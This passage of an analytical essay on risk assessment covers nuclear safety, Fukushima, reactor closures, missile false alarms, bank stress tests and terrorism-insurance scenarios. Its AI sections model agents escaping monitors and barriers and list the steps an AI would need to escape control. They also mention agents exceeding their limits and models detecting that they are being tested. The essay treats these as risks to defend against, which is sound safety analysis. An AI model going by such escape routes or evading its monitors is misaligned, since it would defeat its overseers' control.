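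The calculations still have gaps. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the industry, objected that plant assessments assumed full compliance with safety rules, although inspectors reported more than a thousand violations a year. The assessments also assumed that ageing did no damage.

### Safety that doesn't depend on one number

Nuclear engineers had an older way of handling uncertainty, called defence in depth. They put several barriers between the fuel and the public, including metal tubes around the uranium, a steel vessel, emergency cooling and a containment building, with evacuation plans in case all of them fail. A second barrier helps even when nobody knows the exact odds of each failure.

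In the 1960s, General Electric proposed making emergency cooling so reliable that containment could be designed on the assumption that the cooling would work. Clifford Beck, a technical adviser to the regulator, replied that the company had missed the value of "independent lines of defense which differ in nature and in objective". The regulator rejected the proposal, though it later relaxed its containment rules.

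A simple calculation illustrates Beck's point. If three barriers each fail 1 time in 100 and fail independently, all three fail together 1 time in a million. But if a flood disables all three in 1 case out of 10,000, the chance of total failure rises to roughly 1 in 10,000. A fourth barrier would restore most of the lost protection if it stood on higher ground, but would add almost none if the same flood could reach it.

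The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals use numbers as only one part of judging safety. A plant should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident, and no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying from cancer. If 5 in 10,000 people die in accidents each year, the first limit is 5 in 10 million a year. Under the non-numerical goals, nuclear power should not add significantly to people's risks and should be no more dangerous than other ways of generating electricity. The Commission calls its present approach "risk-informed", meaning that it combines calculated probabilities with engineering judgement.

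Both numerical limits concern deaths from radiation. A meltdown that killed almost nobody that way but emptied several towns would hardly count against either.

### Fukushima before the wave

TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, had updated the plant's defences to withstand a tsunami of about 6 metres. In 2002 a government panel estimated a 20% chance that a large tsunami-producing earthquake would occur somewhere along the ocean trench off Japan's Pacific coast within 30 years. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that such an earthquake could send water up to 15.7 metres high onto the site. Managers asked for more study and built no new defences. On 11 March 2011 a wave of around 14 metres flooded most of the backup generators and electrical equipment, and three reactor cores melted.

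Seismologists disagreed about the 2002 estimate, and Japanese courts later acquitted TEPCO's executives of criminal negligence, partly because they doubted the estimate was reliable enough to have required a shutdown. But TEPCO could have made key rooms watertight or put some generators and switchgear uphill without closing the plant, for a tiny fraction of what the accident cost. Under the cost-loss rule, a precaution that cheap is worth taking even if the estimate has only a modest chance of being right. TEPCO was therefore complacent to do nothing, given what its managers knew in 2008.

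### Fukushima after the wave

About 160,000 people left their homes because of the accident, some on government orders and some on their own initiative. Dozens of frail patients died during or soon after hurried moves from hospitals and nursing homes. Fukushima prefecture has since attributed more than 2,300 deaths to the hardships of the disaster, such as interrupted medical care and years in temporary housing.

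Some of those people had lost their homes to the earthquake or the tsunami, so the evacuation did not cause every death. Still, neighbouring Miyagi recorded only about 930 such deaths, although the tsunami killed roughly six times as many people there as in Fukushima. The Japanese government has accepted only one death as caused by radiation, that of a plant worker with lung cancer. The UN's scientific committee on radiation has found no harm to residents' health that it could attribute to exposure.

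These totals don't prove that people should have stayed, because evacuation reduced their exposure and the wind happened to carry most of the radioactive material out to sea. Moving healthy people away was reasonable in the first days, when nobody knew how much more would escape. Moving a bedridden patient without medical support was a much worse decision. The case for keeping people away for years also weakened once officials could measure the contamination.

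In 2017, Ian Waddington, Philip Thomas and colleagues examined the long-term relocations after the Chernobyl and Fukushima accidents, using a ratio called the J-value. This is the cost of a safety measure divided by the most it would be reasonable to spend on the life expectancy it adds, given people's incomes. A J-value above 1 means the measure costs too much. If moving a family costs $100,000 and the extra life expectancy is worth $20,000, J is 5. By this test, none of the long-term relocation at Fukushima was justified, and relocation was justified for only 9% to 22% of the roughly 335,000 people the authorities eventually moved after Chernobyl.

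The J-value leaves out things that matter to a family deciding whether to return, such as fear, the loss of a town's shops and schools, and the wish not to raise children on contaminated land. The researchers also had dose estimates that officials lacked in March 2011. These objections are stronger for the first weeks than for the later years. A government that wanted to respect residents' fears could have told them how much life expectancy was at stake, then paid for whichever they chose, return or resettlement.

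### The price of closing reactors

Japan gradually shut down all its remaining reactors after the accident and burned more imported fuel instead. Electricity prices rose, most of all in regions that had relied heavily on nuclear power. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi used these regional differences to estimate the effect on health. They found that people used less electricity and estimated that about 1,280 more people died in very cold weather in 21 large cities from 2011 to 2014. Those cities had 28% of Japan's population, so the national total would be around 4,500 if the rest of the country responded in the same way.

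The estimate depends on separating the effects of the shutdown from those of other changes in Japan at the time. World fuel prices and a weakening yen also affected bills, and official campaigns urged people to save electricity. The deaths are inferred from a statistical difference, so nobody can name the victims. It would also have been odd to restart every reactor in 2011 without checking whether others had the same weakness as Fukushima.

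But the shutdown lasted much longer than a quick inspection would have. Some 50 reactors running for four years, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident per year, would have had 0.02 expected accidents. Closing them would have broken even on lives only if an accident killed 225,000 people. Using Japan's own record by 2011, one accident in about 1,500 reactor-years, lowers that figure to 34,000, which is still far above the toll at Fukushima, even counting every death the prefecture attributes to the disaster. A meltdown causes other losses besides deaths, but closing the reactors removed only part of the danger, because they still held fuel that needed cooling.

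Germany closed 8 of its 17 reactors in 2011 and the last in 2023. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data from power plants to estimate what would have happened if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. In an early version of their study, they estimated that the resulting air pollution caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year and that the total cost was $12 billion a year. Their published estimate of the cost is lower, between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, and most of it still comes from deaths.

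If each reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident each year, closing eight German reactors avoids an average of 0.0008 accidents a year. To justify spending even €3 billion a year on the closures, an accident would have to cost €3.75 trillion. Japan's official estimate of the cost of Fukushima was about €180 billion in 2016. If the German reactors were ten times more dangerous than assumed, the break-even cost would still be €375 billion.

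Defenders of the phase-out have some good replies. Germany had first agreed to leave nuclear power in the early 2000s, so the 2011 decision mostly restored a plan that a later government had loosened. The prospect of closures may have helped build support for wind and solar power, a benefit the comparison leaves out. A meltdown near a large German city could cost much more than Fukushima did, and closing reactors also stops them producing waste. These points weaken the case against the phase-out, but they probably don't justify the years in which coal replaced nuclear power, because Germany could have closed its coal plants first.

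Both countries' closures therefore look like overreactions, Japan's mainly because they lasted so long. Other governments have since moved towards nuclear power. PBS NewsHour's *More countries are turning to nuclear power* (2026) reports that about 70 reactors are under construction.

### Warnings of a war that had not started

Officers who watch for nuclear attack have far less time to decide than evacuation planners. On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air defence command showed a massive Soviet missile attack, and fighter aircraft took off. Someone had fed a training scenario into the live warning system. Officers checked directly with the satellites and radar stations, which had detected no missiles, and called off the alert within minutes.

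On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real first strike would involve many more than five and did not trust the system. He reported a false alarm before ground radar could confirm it. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected off clouds as missile launches.

A simple calculation supports waiting for a second source before acting on an alarm. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000, and a warning system detects every attack but also raises a false alarm once in 1,000 days. After an alarm, the chance that an attack is real is only about 1%. If a second, independent system with the same record also raises an alarm, the chance rises to about 91%. If the second system reports nothing, there is no attack, because it would have detected one.

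Two warning systems can check each other only if they fail for different reasons. In 1979 several command centres saw the same attack on their screens, but their data came from the same computer, so their agreement was no evidence that the attack was real. The US military looks for confirmation from both satellites, which detect the heat of a launch, and radar, which detects the missiles themselves. Confirmation takes time, and a missile from a submarine can arrive in about ten minutes.

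The cryptographer Martin Hellman argued that somebody should estimate how often nuclear deterrence will fail, as engineers do for reactors. A publication from Johns Hopkins APL, an American defence research laboratory, credits his proposal with leading to a study that Congress ordered. The resulting report, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), reviews methods but gives no estimate. It finds little direct evidence to base one on, and considers the policy value of a single overall figure unclear.

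An event tree for war could start with false alarms, which historians can roughly count. Later branches would need the probability that a frightened leader orders a launch, which depends on the leader, the crisis and what each side believes about the other. The National Academies committee thinks the same methods work better on smaller questions, such as how likely a detector at a border crossing is to pick up a given amount of radiation.

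### Event trees for AI

The risk from AI resembles the risk of war more than the risk of a reactor accident. An engineer can list a power station's parts and look up how often each one fails. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that a modern AI system doesn't divide into parts like that, and that it may fail in ways nobody had thought of. Unlike a reactor part, an AI system might also look for ways around its safeguards.

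In an event tree with invented numbers, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) attempts something forbidden in 1 task out of 1,000. A monitor misses 1 attempt in 100, and the barriers around the agent fail to stop 1 in 100 of those missed attempts. The result is one escape per 10 million tasks, so a company whose agents perform 100 million tasks a day should expect ten escapes a day. Calculating the risk across the whole fleet matters even more for software than for reactors. Copies of one model also share the same flaws, so failures may come in clusters.

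None of the three inputs is easy to measure. For the first, researchers publish failure rates from tests, but *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents (2026)* explains that these usually count failures within a fixed number of steps, not failures per attempt. Suppose one agent makes 100 forbidden attempts, each with a 0.1% chance of success, and another makes 10 attempts with a 1% chance each. Both break out in roughly 10% of tests. Stopping each agent after one attempt would leave the first with a 0.1% risk and the second with a 1% risk.

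The steps are also unlikely to be independent. An AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Yet most current risk models assume independence, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts. If an attack has five steps with a 50% chance each, it succeeds about 3% of the time when the steps are independent and 50% of the time when they succeed or fail together. Estimating the dependencies is also hard, because even 10 inputs form 45 pairs.

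The most detailed attempt so far concerns cyberattacks, where at least some records exist. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success and the damage, first without AI and then with it. Experts estimated AI's effect from its scores on two hacking tests. In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time increased the expected damage.

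Nine human experts gave estimates for only one of the nine attacks, and the team used language models to simulate experts for the rest. On the attack both groups assessed, the models' risk estimates were lower than the humans' and expressed with more certainty. Asking AI systems how dangerous AI systems are is also somewhat circular, as Jackson and colleagues note. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published them so that specialists could see where they disagree, which is more candid than the 1975 summary.

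Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors instead for broad bands, such as powers of ten, and a written record of every assumption. A band of "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000" may still be wrong, but readers are unlikely to mistake it for a measurement. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found that all five industries they studied, including nuclear power, combine probabilities with fixed requirements that must hold whatever the odds. They want the same for AI but concede that nobody can yet prove much about what an opaque model will never do. For now, fixed requirements would have to apply to the system's surroundings, such as which networks it can reach.

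Defence in depth requires less knowledge than calculating the odds of an accident, but with AI, as at Fukushima, one cause can disable several layers at once. If a company uses one AI model to do the work and a copy of it as the monitor, a single flaw may defeat both. A monitor of a different design, plus a network restriction that doesn't depend on any model's judgement, would be closer to what Beck had in mind.

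Better data would help as well. Eide and colleagues could count power failures because plants had to report them, and the UN's scientific panel on AI has called for similar incident reporting after developers disclosed a series of cases in 2026 in which agents exceeded their limits. Such records would improve the estimates for the early branches of the tree, but they would help little with the last one, where a failure becomes a catastrophe, because that has not happened.

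Jackson and colleagues warn that many AI risk models cover only some of the possible scenarios, so their totals may be lower bounds. If a model's total exceeds the threshold for taking a precaution, and its inputs are sound, the omitted scenarios can only strengthen the case for taking it. A total below the threshold doesn't show that the precaution is unnecessary, because the scenario that matters may be missing from the model.

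## Stress tests that need no probability

Bank supervisors can use stress tests to prepare for a disaster without first agreeing on its odds. They describe a bad scenario, calculate what it would do to each bank without factoring in how likely it is, and make any bank that would not survive it raise more money or take fewer risks.

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), America's central bank, tests the largest banks every year. RegReport's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026) gives the main assumptions of the latest scenario. Unemployment rises by nearly 5.5 percentage points to 10%, house prices fall by about 30%, and commercial property prices fall by 39%.

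### From a scenario to a shortfall

A bank's capital is roughly what it owns minus what it owes. It absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Suppose a bank has made $100 billion of loans and has $10 billion of capital, so its capital ratio is 10%. (Real supervisors count safer loans at less than their full value.) Using data from past recessions, supervisors estimate what share of each kind of loan the bank would lose in the scenario, and how much it would still earn:

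| | Calculation | $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Capital at the start | | 10.0 |
| Losses on mortgages | 3% of 60 | −1.8 |
| Losses on commercial property loans | 15% of 30 | −4.5 |
| Losses on credit cards | 18% of 10 | −1.8 |
| Income before losses | | +3.0 |
| **Capital at the end** | | **4.9** |

The ratio falls to 4.9%. If the pass mark is 6%, the bank is $1.1 billion short, and supervisors can order it to sell new shares or stop paying dividends until it has filled the gap. The bank could also reach 6% by cutting its lending to about $82 billion. Supervisors usually want to avoid that, because a recession gets worse if every bank cuts lending at once.

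The result depends heavily on the scenario. If commercial property loans lost 10% instead of 15%, the bank would finish with 6.4% and pass.

### Survival instead of likelihood

Supervisors aim for scenarios that are "severe but plausible". Two economists may disagree about whether such a deep recession comes once in 25 years or once in 200, and they could argue for months without persuading each other, as the AI experts and superforecasters did. They can still agree that this bank would be $1.1 billion short if the recession came.

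Stress tests still require some judgment about likelihood. No bank could survive if all its borrowers defaulted, so someone has to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to test. Past recessions offer a guide, since American unemployment reached 10.8% in 1982 and 10% in 2009. Someone also has to decide whether survival is worth the price. Suppose the extra capital costs the economy $50 million a year by making loans slightly more expensive, and would prevent a failure costing $20 billion. By the cost-loss rule, the capital is worthwhile if the recession has more than a 1-in-400 chance of happening each year. Both economists should then support it. Stress tests are most useful when the remedy costs this little compared with the loss it would prevent.

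In June 2026, the Bank of England published a scenario in which trade breaks down, inflation soars and British output collapses. The Bank was checking whether the financial system could cope, which is a reason to publish a frightening scenario even when nobody expects it. Such a scenario is easy to mistake for a forecast. *City AM* covered this one under the headline *Bank of England reveals Armageddon-style scenario for stress test* (Lyon, 2026).

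### The American test of 2009

The United States first stress-tested its largest banks during a financial crisis. By early 2009, investors didn't know how much the banks would lose on mortgages, so they assumed the worst and refused to provide capital. The government tested 19 firms, which held two-thirds of the assets in the American banking system (Bernanke, 2009, *Statement regarding the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*). More than 150 examiners, economists and other specialists worked on the test.

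On 7 May, the Federal Reserve published each firm's results in *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009). Under the worse of two scenarios, the 19 firms would lose about $600 billion over two years. Ten of them needed $185 billion more capital than they had at the end of 2008. They had already covered $110 billion of that by selling businesses, converting shares and earning profits, so they still needed $75 billion.

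The ten firms had six months to raise the money, and the Treasury was ready to provide public capital to any that couldn't. The Federal Reserve (2009) reported that by November they had added more than $77 billion of common equity. Nine of the ten raised enough private money. GMAC, formerly the lending arm of General Motors, took additional government money.

Michael Barr, who worked at the Treasury during the test and is now a Fed governor, calls it "remarkably successful". In *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025), he points out that bank shares recovered after the results, and that the price of insuring large banks' debts fell back to its level before the worst of the crisis. But share prices had reached their low in March, two months before the results, and the Fed was buying huge quantities of bonds at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of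 the recovery the test caused.

In a 2010 study, Stavros Peristiani, Donald Morgan and Vanessa Savino of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that investors had largely worked out before the stress test results came out which banks would be short of capital, but not how short. Shares in banks with unexpectedly large gaps fell when the results were released. The test therefore gave investors new information, though that doesn't prove it ended the panic.

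The scenario was not especially severe. It assumed average unemployment of 8.9% in 2009 and 10.3% in 2010, and the actual figures were 9.3% and 9.6%. The published details and the public backstop probably did more for the test's credibility than the scenario's severity did. Because a bank that failed the test could get capital from the Treasury, supervisors could announce the result without starting a run on the bank.

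### Banks that passed and then failed

The United States had already tied capital requirements to a stress test once, and it had gone badly. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are companies that buy home loans from banks and guarantee them. From 2002, their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, used a stress test to calculate how much capital they needed. In July 2008 the regulator still described both as adequately capitalised. The government took control of them that September and eventually put in about $190 billion.

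Frame, Gerardi and Willen, in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, examined how the test treated the most common American mortgage, a 30-year fixed-rate loan. They found two main faults. The regulator never updated the model or its parameters while the rule was in force, although lending standards changed a great deal during the housing boom. The test also assumed too mild a fall in house prices. Congress had set much of the scenario in a 1992 law, which required the regulator to base it on the worst regional losses on record. The regulator used a slump in a few southern states in the 1980s, and nothing in that record resembled a nationwide fall.

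Politics constrained Europe's bank stress tests. In July 2010, supervisors tested 91 banks and announced that seven had failed, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed. Four months later, Ireland needed an €85 billion rescue, largely because of its banks. In March 2011, Ireland's central bank published a much harsher test in which the two banks needed €18.5 billion, five times the total shortfall in the European test.

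In 2010, investors feared that a European government would default on its debts. But European authorities were lending to Greece to prevent a default, and could hardly publish a scenario that assumed their efforts would fail. That year's stress test applied losses only to the government bonds that banks were holding to trade, not to the larger quantity they planned to keep until maturity.

In July 2011, the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed a second European test with a capital ratio of 10.4% under stress, more than twice the pass mark of 5%. Three months later, Belgium, France and Luxembourg had to rescue it. Dexia had funded long-term loans with short-term borrowing, which its lenders stopped renewing. The test measured how much a bank could lose on the assumption that it could keep borrowing.

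The second test was useful in one way, because supervisors published each bank's holdings of government bonds, so analysts who distrusted the official scenario could calculate losses under their own. By December, supervisors had raised the pass mark to 9% and valued government bonds at market prices, and the shortfall was €114.7 billion, compared with €2.5 billion in July.

Banks can also prepare for a stress test without preparing for a real recession. Barr describes how some American banks bought "macro hedges" in the late 2010s, contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the Fed's scenario. They were cheap because investors thought such a recession extremely unlikely, and they reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. But the contracts lasted only a short time, and the price of renewing them would have soared in a real downturn.

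### How much of the test to publish

In December 2024, banking trade associations sued the Federal Reserve over the secrecy of its stress test. Since 2020, the test has directly determined part of each large bank's capital requirement, which is at least 4.5% of the bank's risk-weighted assets, plus a buffer based on how far its capital ratio falls in the test, plus a year's planned dividends. The complaint was reasonable, because the banks knew the general method but couldn't see or challenge the full calculations behind requirements worth billions of dollars.

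In April 2025 the Fed proposed averaging stress test results over two years, and in October it proposed publishing its models and draft scenarios for comment. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025), each year's draft scenarios would appear by 15 October and the final ones by 15 February. ABA Banking Journal (2025) quotes Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, criticising "unreasonable year-over-year volatility" and the lack of any meaningful appeals process. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, another Fed governor, Waller (2025), expected public comments to improve the models.

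Barr voted against the plan. He compared full disclosure to handing out exam questions in advance, and set out ten objections in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025). He argued that banks would move into assets whose risks the published models underestimated, perhaps all into the same ones. They would object to assumptions that raised their requirements but not to those that were too generous, so the test would get easier over time. They might also neglect their own risk management and copy the Fed's models. And the models would become outdated, as the housing regulator's had, if every important change required public comment.

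Barr also said that three of the revised models would have raised banks' capital ratios after the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, equivalent to $115 billion of capital. The Fed replied that changes to a fourth model, which projects income, would largely cancel out this increase. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the new version relied on estimates from the banks.

In February 2026, the Fed froze the buffers until 2027 so it could consider comments first. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, objected that this left the buffers at "outdated levels". Campbell (2026), in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, reports that the banks' combined capital fell by less in the June test than in any other since the 2020 reform.

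The Fed adopted its stress test changes on 30 September by six votes to one, according to *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026). *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (鲍), a Chinese report on the vote, says that averaging will begin in 2028 and that the Fed expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in requirements without materially changing their overall level.

Simple arithmetic also shows that averaging two years of results halves the typical change in a bank's buffer, if results vary at random from year to year. If a bank's capital ratio falls by 3 points in one test, 3 in the next and 5 in the third, its buffer would normally rise by 2 points after the third test. With averaging, it rises by only 1. But if the bank really has become riskier, its requirement doesn't fully catch up until the following year.

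Both sides can find support in the housing regulator's test. An earlier version of the study, *Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2013), describes that test as "fully disclosed". Publication didn't bring the outside criticism that might have saved the test, which weakens Waller's argument. But a secret model can become outdated just as easily if nobody updates it. The Fed plans to revise its models and invite comments every year, so outsiders will be able to check Barr's prediction by counting how many revisions raise projected losses and how many lower them.

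Barr proposes to stop using the test to set capital requirements. Ordinary rules would set higher requirements instead, and supervisors could then keep the test unpredictable and run several scenarios. He concedes that requirements would fit individual banks less well. Banking Dive quotes Sarah Flowers of the Bank Policy Institute, one of the groups that sued, saying his plan would "abandon" progress on transparency. The plan would at least remove much of the banks' reason to game the test, since a good result would no longer lower their requirements.

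### Starting from the failure

An ordinary stress test finds only the weaknesses that its scenario exposes. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The bank had grown too recently to be subject to the Federal Reserve's stress test, but the test might not have helped, because its main scenario in 2022 was a recession in which interest rates fell.

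In a reverse stress test, a bank assumes that it has failed and works back to what could have caused it. British regulators have required this since 2010. The invented bank drops below the 6% pass mark when its losses reach $7 billion. If mortgages and credit cards lose $3.6 billion as before, losses of just over 11% on commercial property loans are enough to bring the total to $7 billion. The bank's staff can then ask what might cause losses that large. For example, employers might replace office workers with software and give up their offices. The staff should also look for causes that don't involve bad loans. At Dexia, for example, someone might have asked what would happen if nobody renewed the bank's short-term borrowing.

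British banks also have to consider how likely each route to failure is, but they do this at the end, when they are judging something specific that they may be able to prevent cheaply. The method's main weakness is that staff can list only the causes they think of.

The same approach could be useful for loss of control over an AI system, because people who disagree about whether it could ever happen can still work out what it would take. The system would probably have to copy itself out of the developer's computers, find other computers to run on, pay for them, and avoid being noticed. A developer or government can look for ways to block each step. A sceptic might support some of these measures, since many would also stop people from stealing the system.

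### AI scenarios in British finance

In January 2026, the Treasury Committee of Britain's House of Commons called on the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run AI-specific stress tests. Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that the committee accused both regulators of a "wait and see" approach. Neither was running AI-specific tests for cyberattacks or market shocks, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). The committee also complained that the Treasury had not used its power to place major cloud and AI providers under financial regulators' oversight.

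The committee published the authorities' replies in April. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Sarah Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank, rejected the phrase "wait and see" but agreed that stress tests were valuable. She wrote that financial firms did not yet seem to be using advanced AI in ways that endangered the whole system, though the risks could grow rapidly. The Bank was working AI into its existing tests and developing simulations of AI agents trading in financial markets. An industry group the Bank helps lead had also published two "severe but plausible" scenarios of AI-assisted cyberattacks. The Treasury was still gathering evidence on which providers to designate.

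The authorities are considering several dangers that need different tests. One is a collapse in the value of AI companies, which an ordinary test of bank capital can cover. The Bank of England is already running a system-wide exercise in which AI valuations fall as part of a global recession. It includes asset managers and investors as well as banks. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports that turmoil caused by AI is one option for the next exercise, though officials had not decided.

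Another danger is that many firms' AI agents react to the same news in the same way. Suppose each firm's sales lower the price of an asset by 0.5%. A firm tested alone would expect to lose very little by selling, but if 20 firms sell together, the price falls by about 10%. Only a test that includes all of them can reveal the larger fall. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned in November that such agents could make market swings worse.

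Attacks and breakdowns could stop a bank from making payments even if it had plenty of capital, so the relevant measure is how quickly it can restore the service. British rules already require banks to set an impact tolerance for each important service, which is the longest the service can be down before the disruption causes intolerable harm. The 2026 scenario in the Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* is the failure of a cloud provider. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the 2027 test will include a scenario about the most advanced AI models. In a separate exercise planned for December 2026, the authorities would practise coordinating their response to several AI-related incidents at once.

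The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) says that cyber and operational risks "have risen significantly" and mentions recent incidents in which developers had trouble controlling AI agents. In a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 88% of financial firms expected the cyber abilities of advanced AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

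The committee's criticism was partly fair. The Bank was not idle, and testing a cloud failure first made sense because banks already depended on cloud providers. But the test the committee called for in January 2026 will not happen until 2027, and AI models may be considerably more capable by then. Taking part is also voluntary, and the Bank describes the test as exploratory. A bank that does badly will learn something, but it won't face an automatic requirement like the one that followed the American test of 2009.

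### A pass mark for AI

A government could run a similar test on services outside finance. Suppose hospitals rely on one company's AI system to schedule staff, read scans and order medicines, and it stops working for ten days. Every day, 60,000 patients need care that can't wait, but without the system hospitals can treat only 45,000, a shortfall of 15,000 a day. If training and paper procedures would let each hospital treat another 50 patients a day, the government would need to prepare 300 hospitals. Officials can calculate the shortfall without knowing the chance of an outage, though they would need at least a rough idea of it to decide whether the training is worth its price.

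For an AI developer, the closest equivalent of a bank's capital would be its safeguards:

| | Bank | Government | AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scenario** | Deep recession | AI provider fails for ten days | A model tries to escape from its test environment |
| **Balance sheet** | Capital | Trained staff, other suppliers, paper procedures | Monitors, network barriers, staff who can shut the model down |
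| **Pass mark** | Capital ratio stays above 6% | Every urgent patient gets care | No attempt reaches an outside network |
| **Remedy** | Raise capital | Train staff, sign up a second supplier | Add barriers, and limit the model's use until it passes |

A developer's balance sheet would be of little use in such a stress test because it doesn't measure harm to other people. A rich company could survive a disaster that killed thousands of them.

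A bank can use a dollar of capital to cover a loss from any cause, but safeguards are more specialised. Stockpiled vaccines don't help when a cloud provider fails, and a good monitor doesn't help someone who has caught an engineered virus. Governments would therefore need several tests, and couldn't let a high score on one make up for a low score on another.

Meeting the developer's pass mark is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a company stages 1,000 escape attempts and stops them all, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, the company in the previous section's invented example, whose agents made 100,000 forbidden attempts a day, would have about 300 escapes a day. Real attempts may also differ from staged ones, particularly if the model detects that it is being tested. That possibility makes Barr's worry about leaked exam questions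 more serious for AI than for banks. A regulator could publish the method and the results but keep the particular attempts secret until the test was over.

Tests of this kind cannot set a pass mark for human extinction, because there would be no survivors with reserves to measure. Supervisors can test only the earlier stages, such as whether a company would notice an AI system's escape and stop it in time. They also have no past cases to show how severe a plausible scenario should be. A sceptic could dismiss a scenario about an uncontrollable system as science fiction, while a worried researcher could consider a milder one useless.

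It is also unclear who would run the test. Supervisors can give orders to banks in their own countries, but few governments have similar powers over AI developers, and many countries depend on developers based elsewhere. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, told the G20 countries in August 2026 that the risks "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*).

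Whoever runs a loss-of-control test would need to settle the remedy beforehand. American supervisors could publish bad results in 2009 because the Treasury had money ready for any bank that failed the test. An AI developer that failed might not be able to buy better safeguards, so the remedy might have to be a restriction on its model. A government might be unwilling to impose one, perhaps because its hospitals and armed forces relied on the company. It would then have the same reason as Europe's supervisors in 2010 to choose a scenario that the company could pass.

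## Separating those who write scenarios from those who price them

Whoever chooses a scenario can influence the result. A government that depends on an AI company may pick a mild one, and a campaigner may pick one so frightening that people don't ask how likely it is. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes splitting the work. One group would write detailed stories of AI catastrophes, and an independent group would underwrite them by estimating how often a loss might happen and how much it would cost, as an insurer does before setting a price.

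An agency, which could be a government body, a charity or an insurer, would run the process in rounds. In each round, it would commission a story, collect the underwriters' estimates, combine them with estimates for disasters that have happened, and publish the story with the revised figures.

Unlike a bank stress test, this process includes estimating a probability, but only after someone has written down exactly what would happen. Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and his three co-authors designed it for deep uncertainty, where people can't agree on probabilities or can't even list the possible events. They hope it will reduce both complacency and overreaction. So far they have modeled the process mathematically but haven't tried it.

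### The car bomb in Atlanta

Part of the process already exists in the United States. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism, so in 2002 Congress agreed that the government would share the largest losses. Every year since 2017, the Treasury has described an imaginary attack to insurers and asked what it would cost them.

The 2024 scenario was a car bomb that scattered radioactive material over part of Atlanta. It specified the time, street corner, wind direction and contaminated area, so an insurer could work out which of its customers would claim. According to a June 2024 U.S. Treasury report, insurers have to estimate and report the total they would owe under their existing policies, and how much of it would fall on them, on their reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) and on the government.

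Insurers estimated that the hypothetical Atlanta attack would cost them about $10.1 billion, compared with $4.3 billion for the previous year's scenario, an attack in Las Vegas. The government would pay about $4.5 billion of the Atlanta losses and recover the money through a surcharge on commercial policies. The true cost would be higher, because many losses would be uninsured, small insurers don't have to submit estimates, and the Treasury left out liability claims as too hard to predict.

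The Treasury doesn't ask how likely the attack is, so its exercise is closer to a stress test than to full underwriting. Carpenter and colleagues would ask that, and they would produce scenarios far more often than once a year.

The Treasury writes a new scenario for each annual survey, according to a March entry in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal. Its modelling has also moved closer to the dangers people associate with AI. The U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) includes ransomware attacks on an email provider and an operating system, and the sudden cancellation of many of the digital certificates that computers use to recognise genuine websites.

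### Events that nobody has imagined

Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into three kinds. Observed events have happened. Imagined events have not, but somebody has described them in enough detail for others to estimate the damage, as the Treasury did with the Atlanta bomb. Unimagined events are those that, in the paper's phrase, God alone knows about. A good story turns an unimagined event into an imagined one, alerting people to a danger they might otherwise discover only when it struck.

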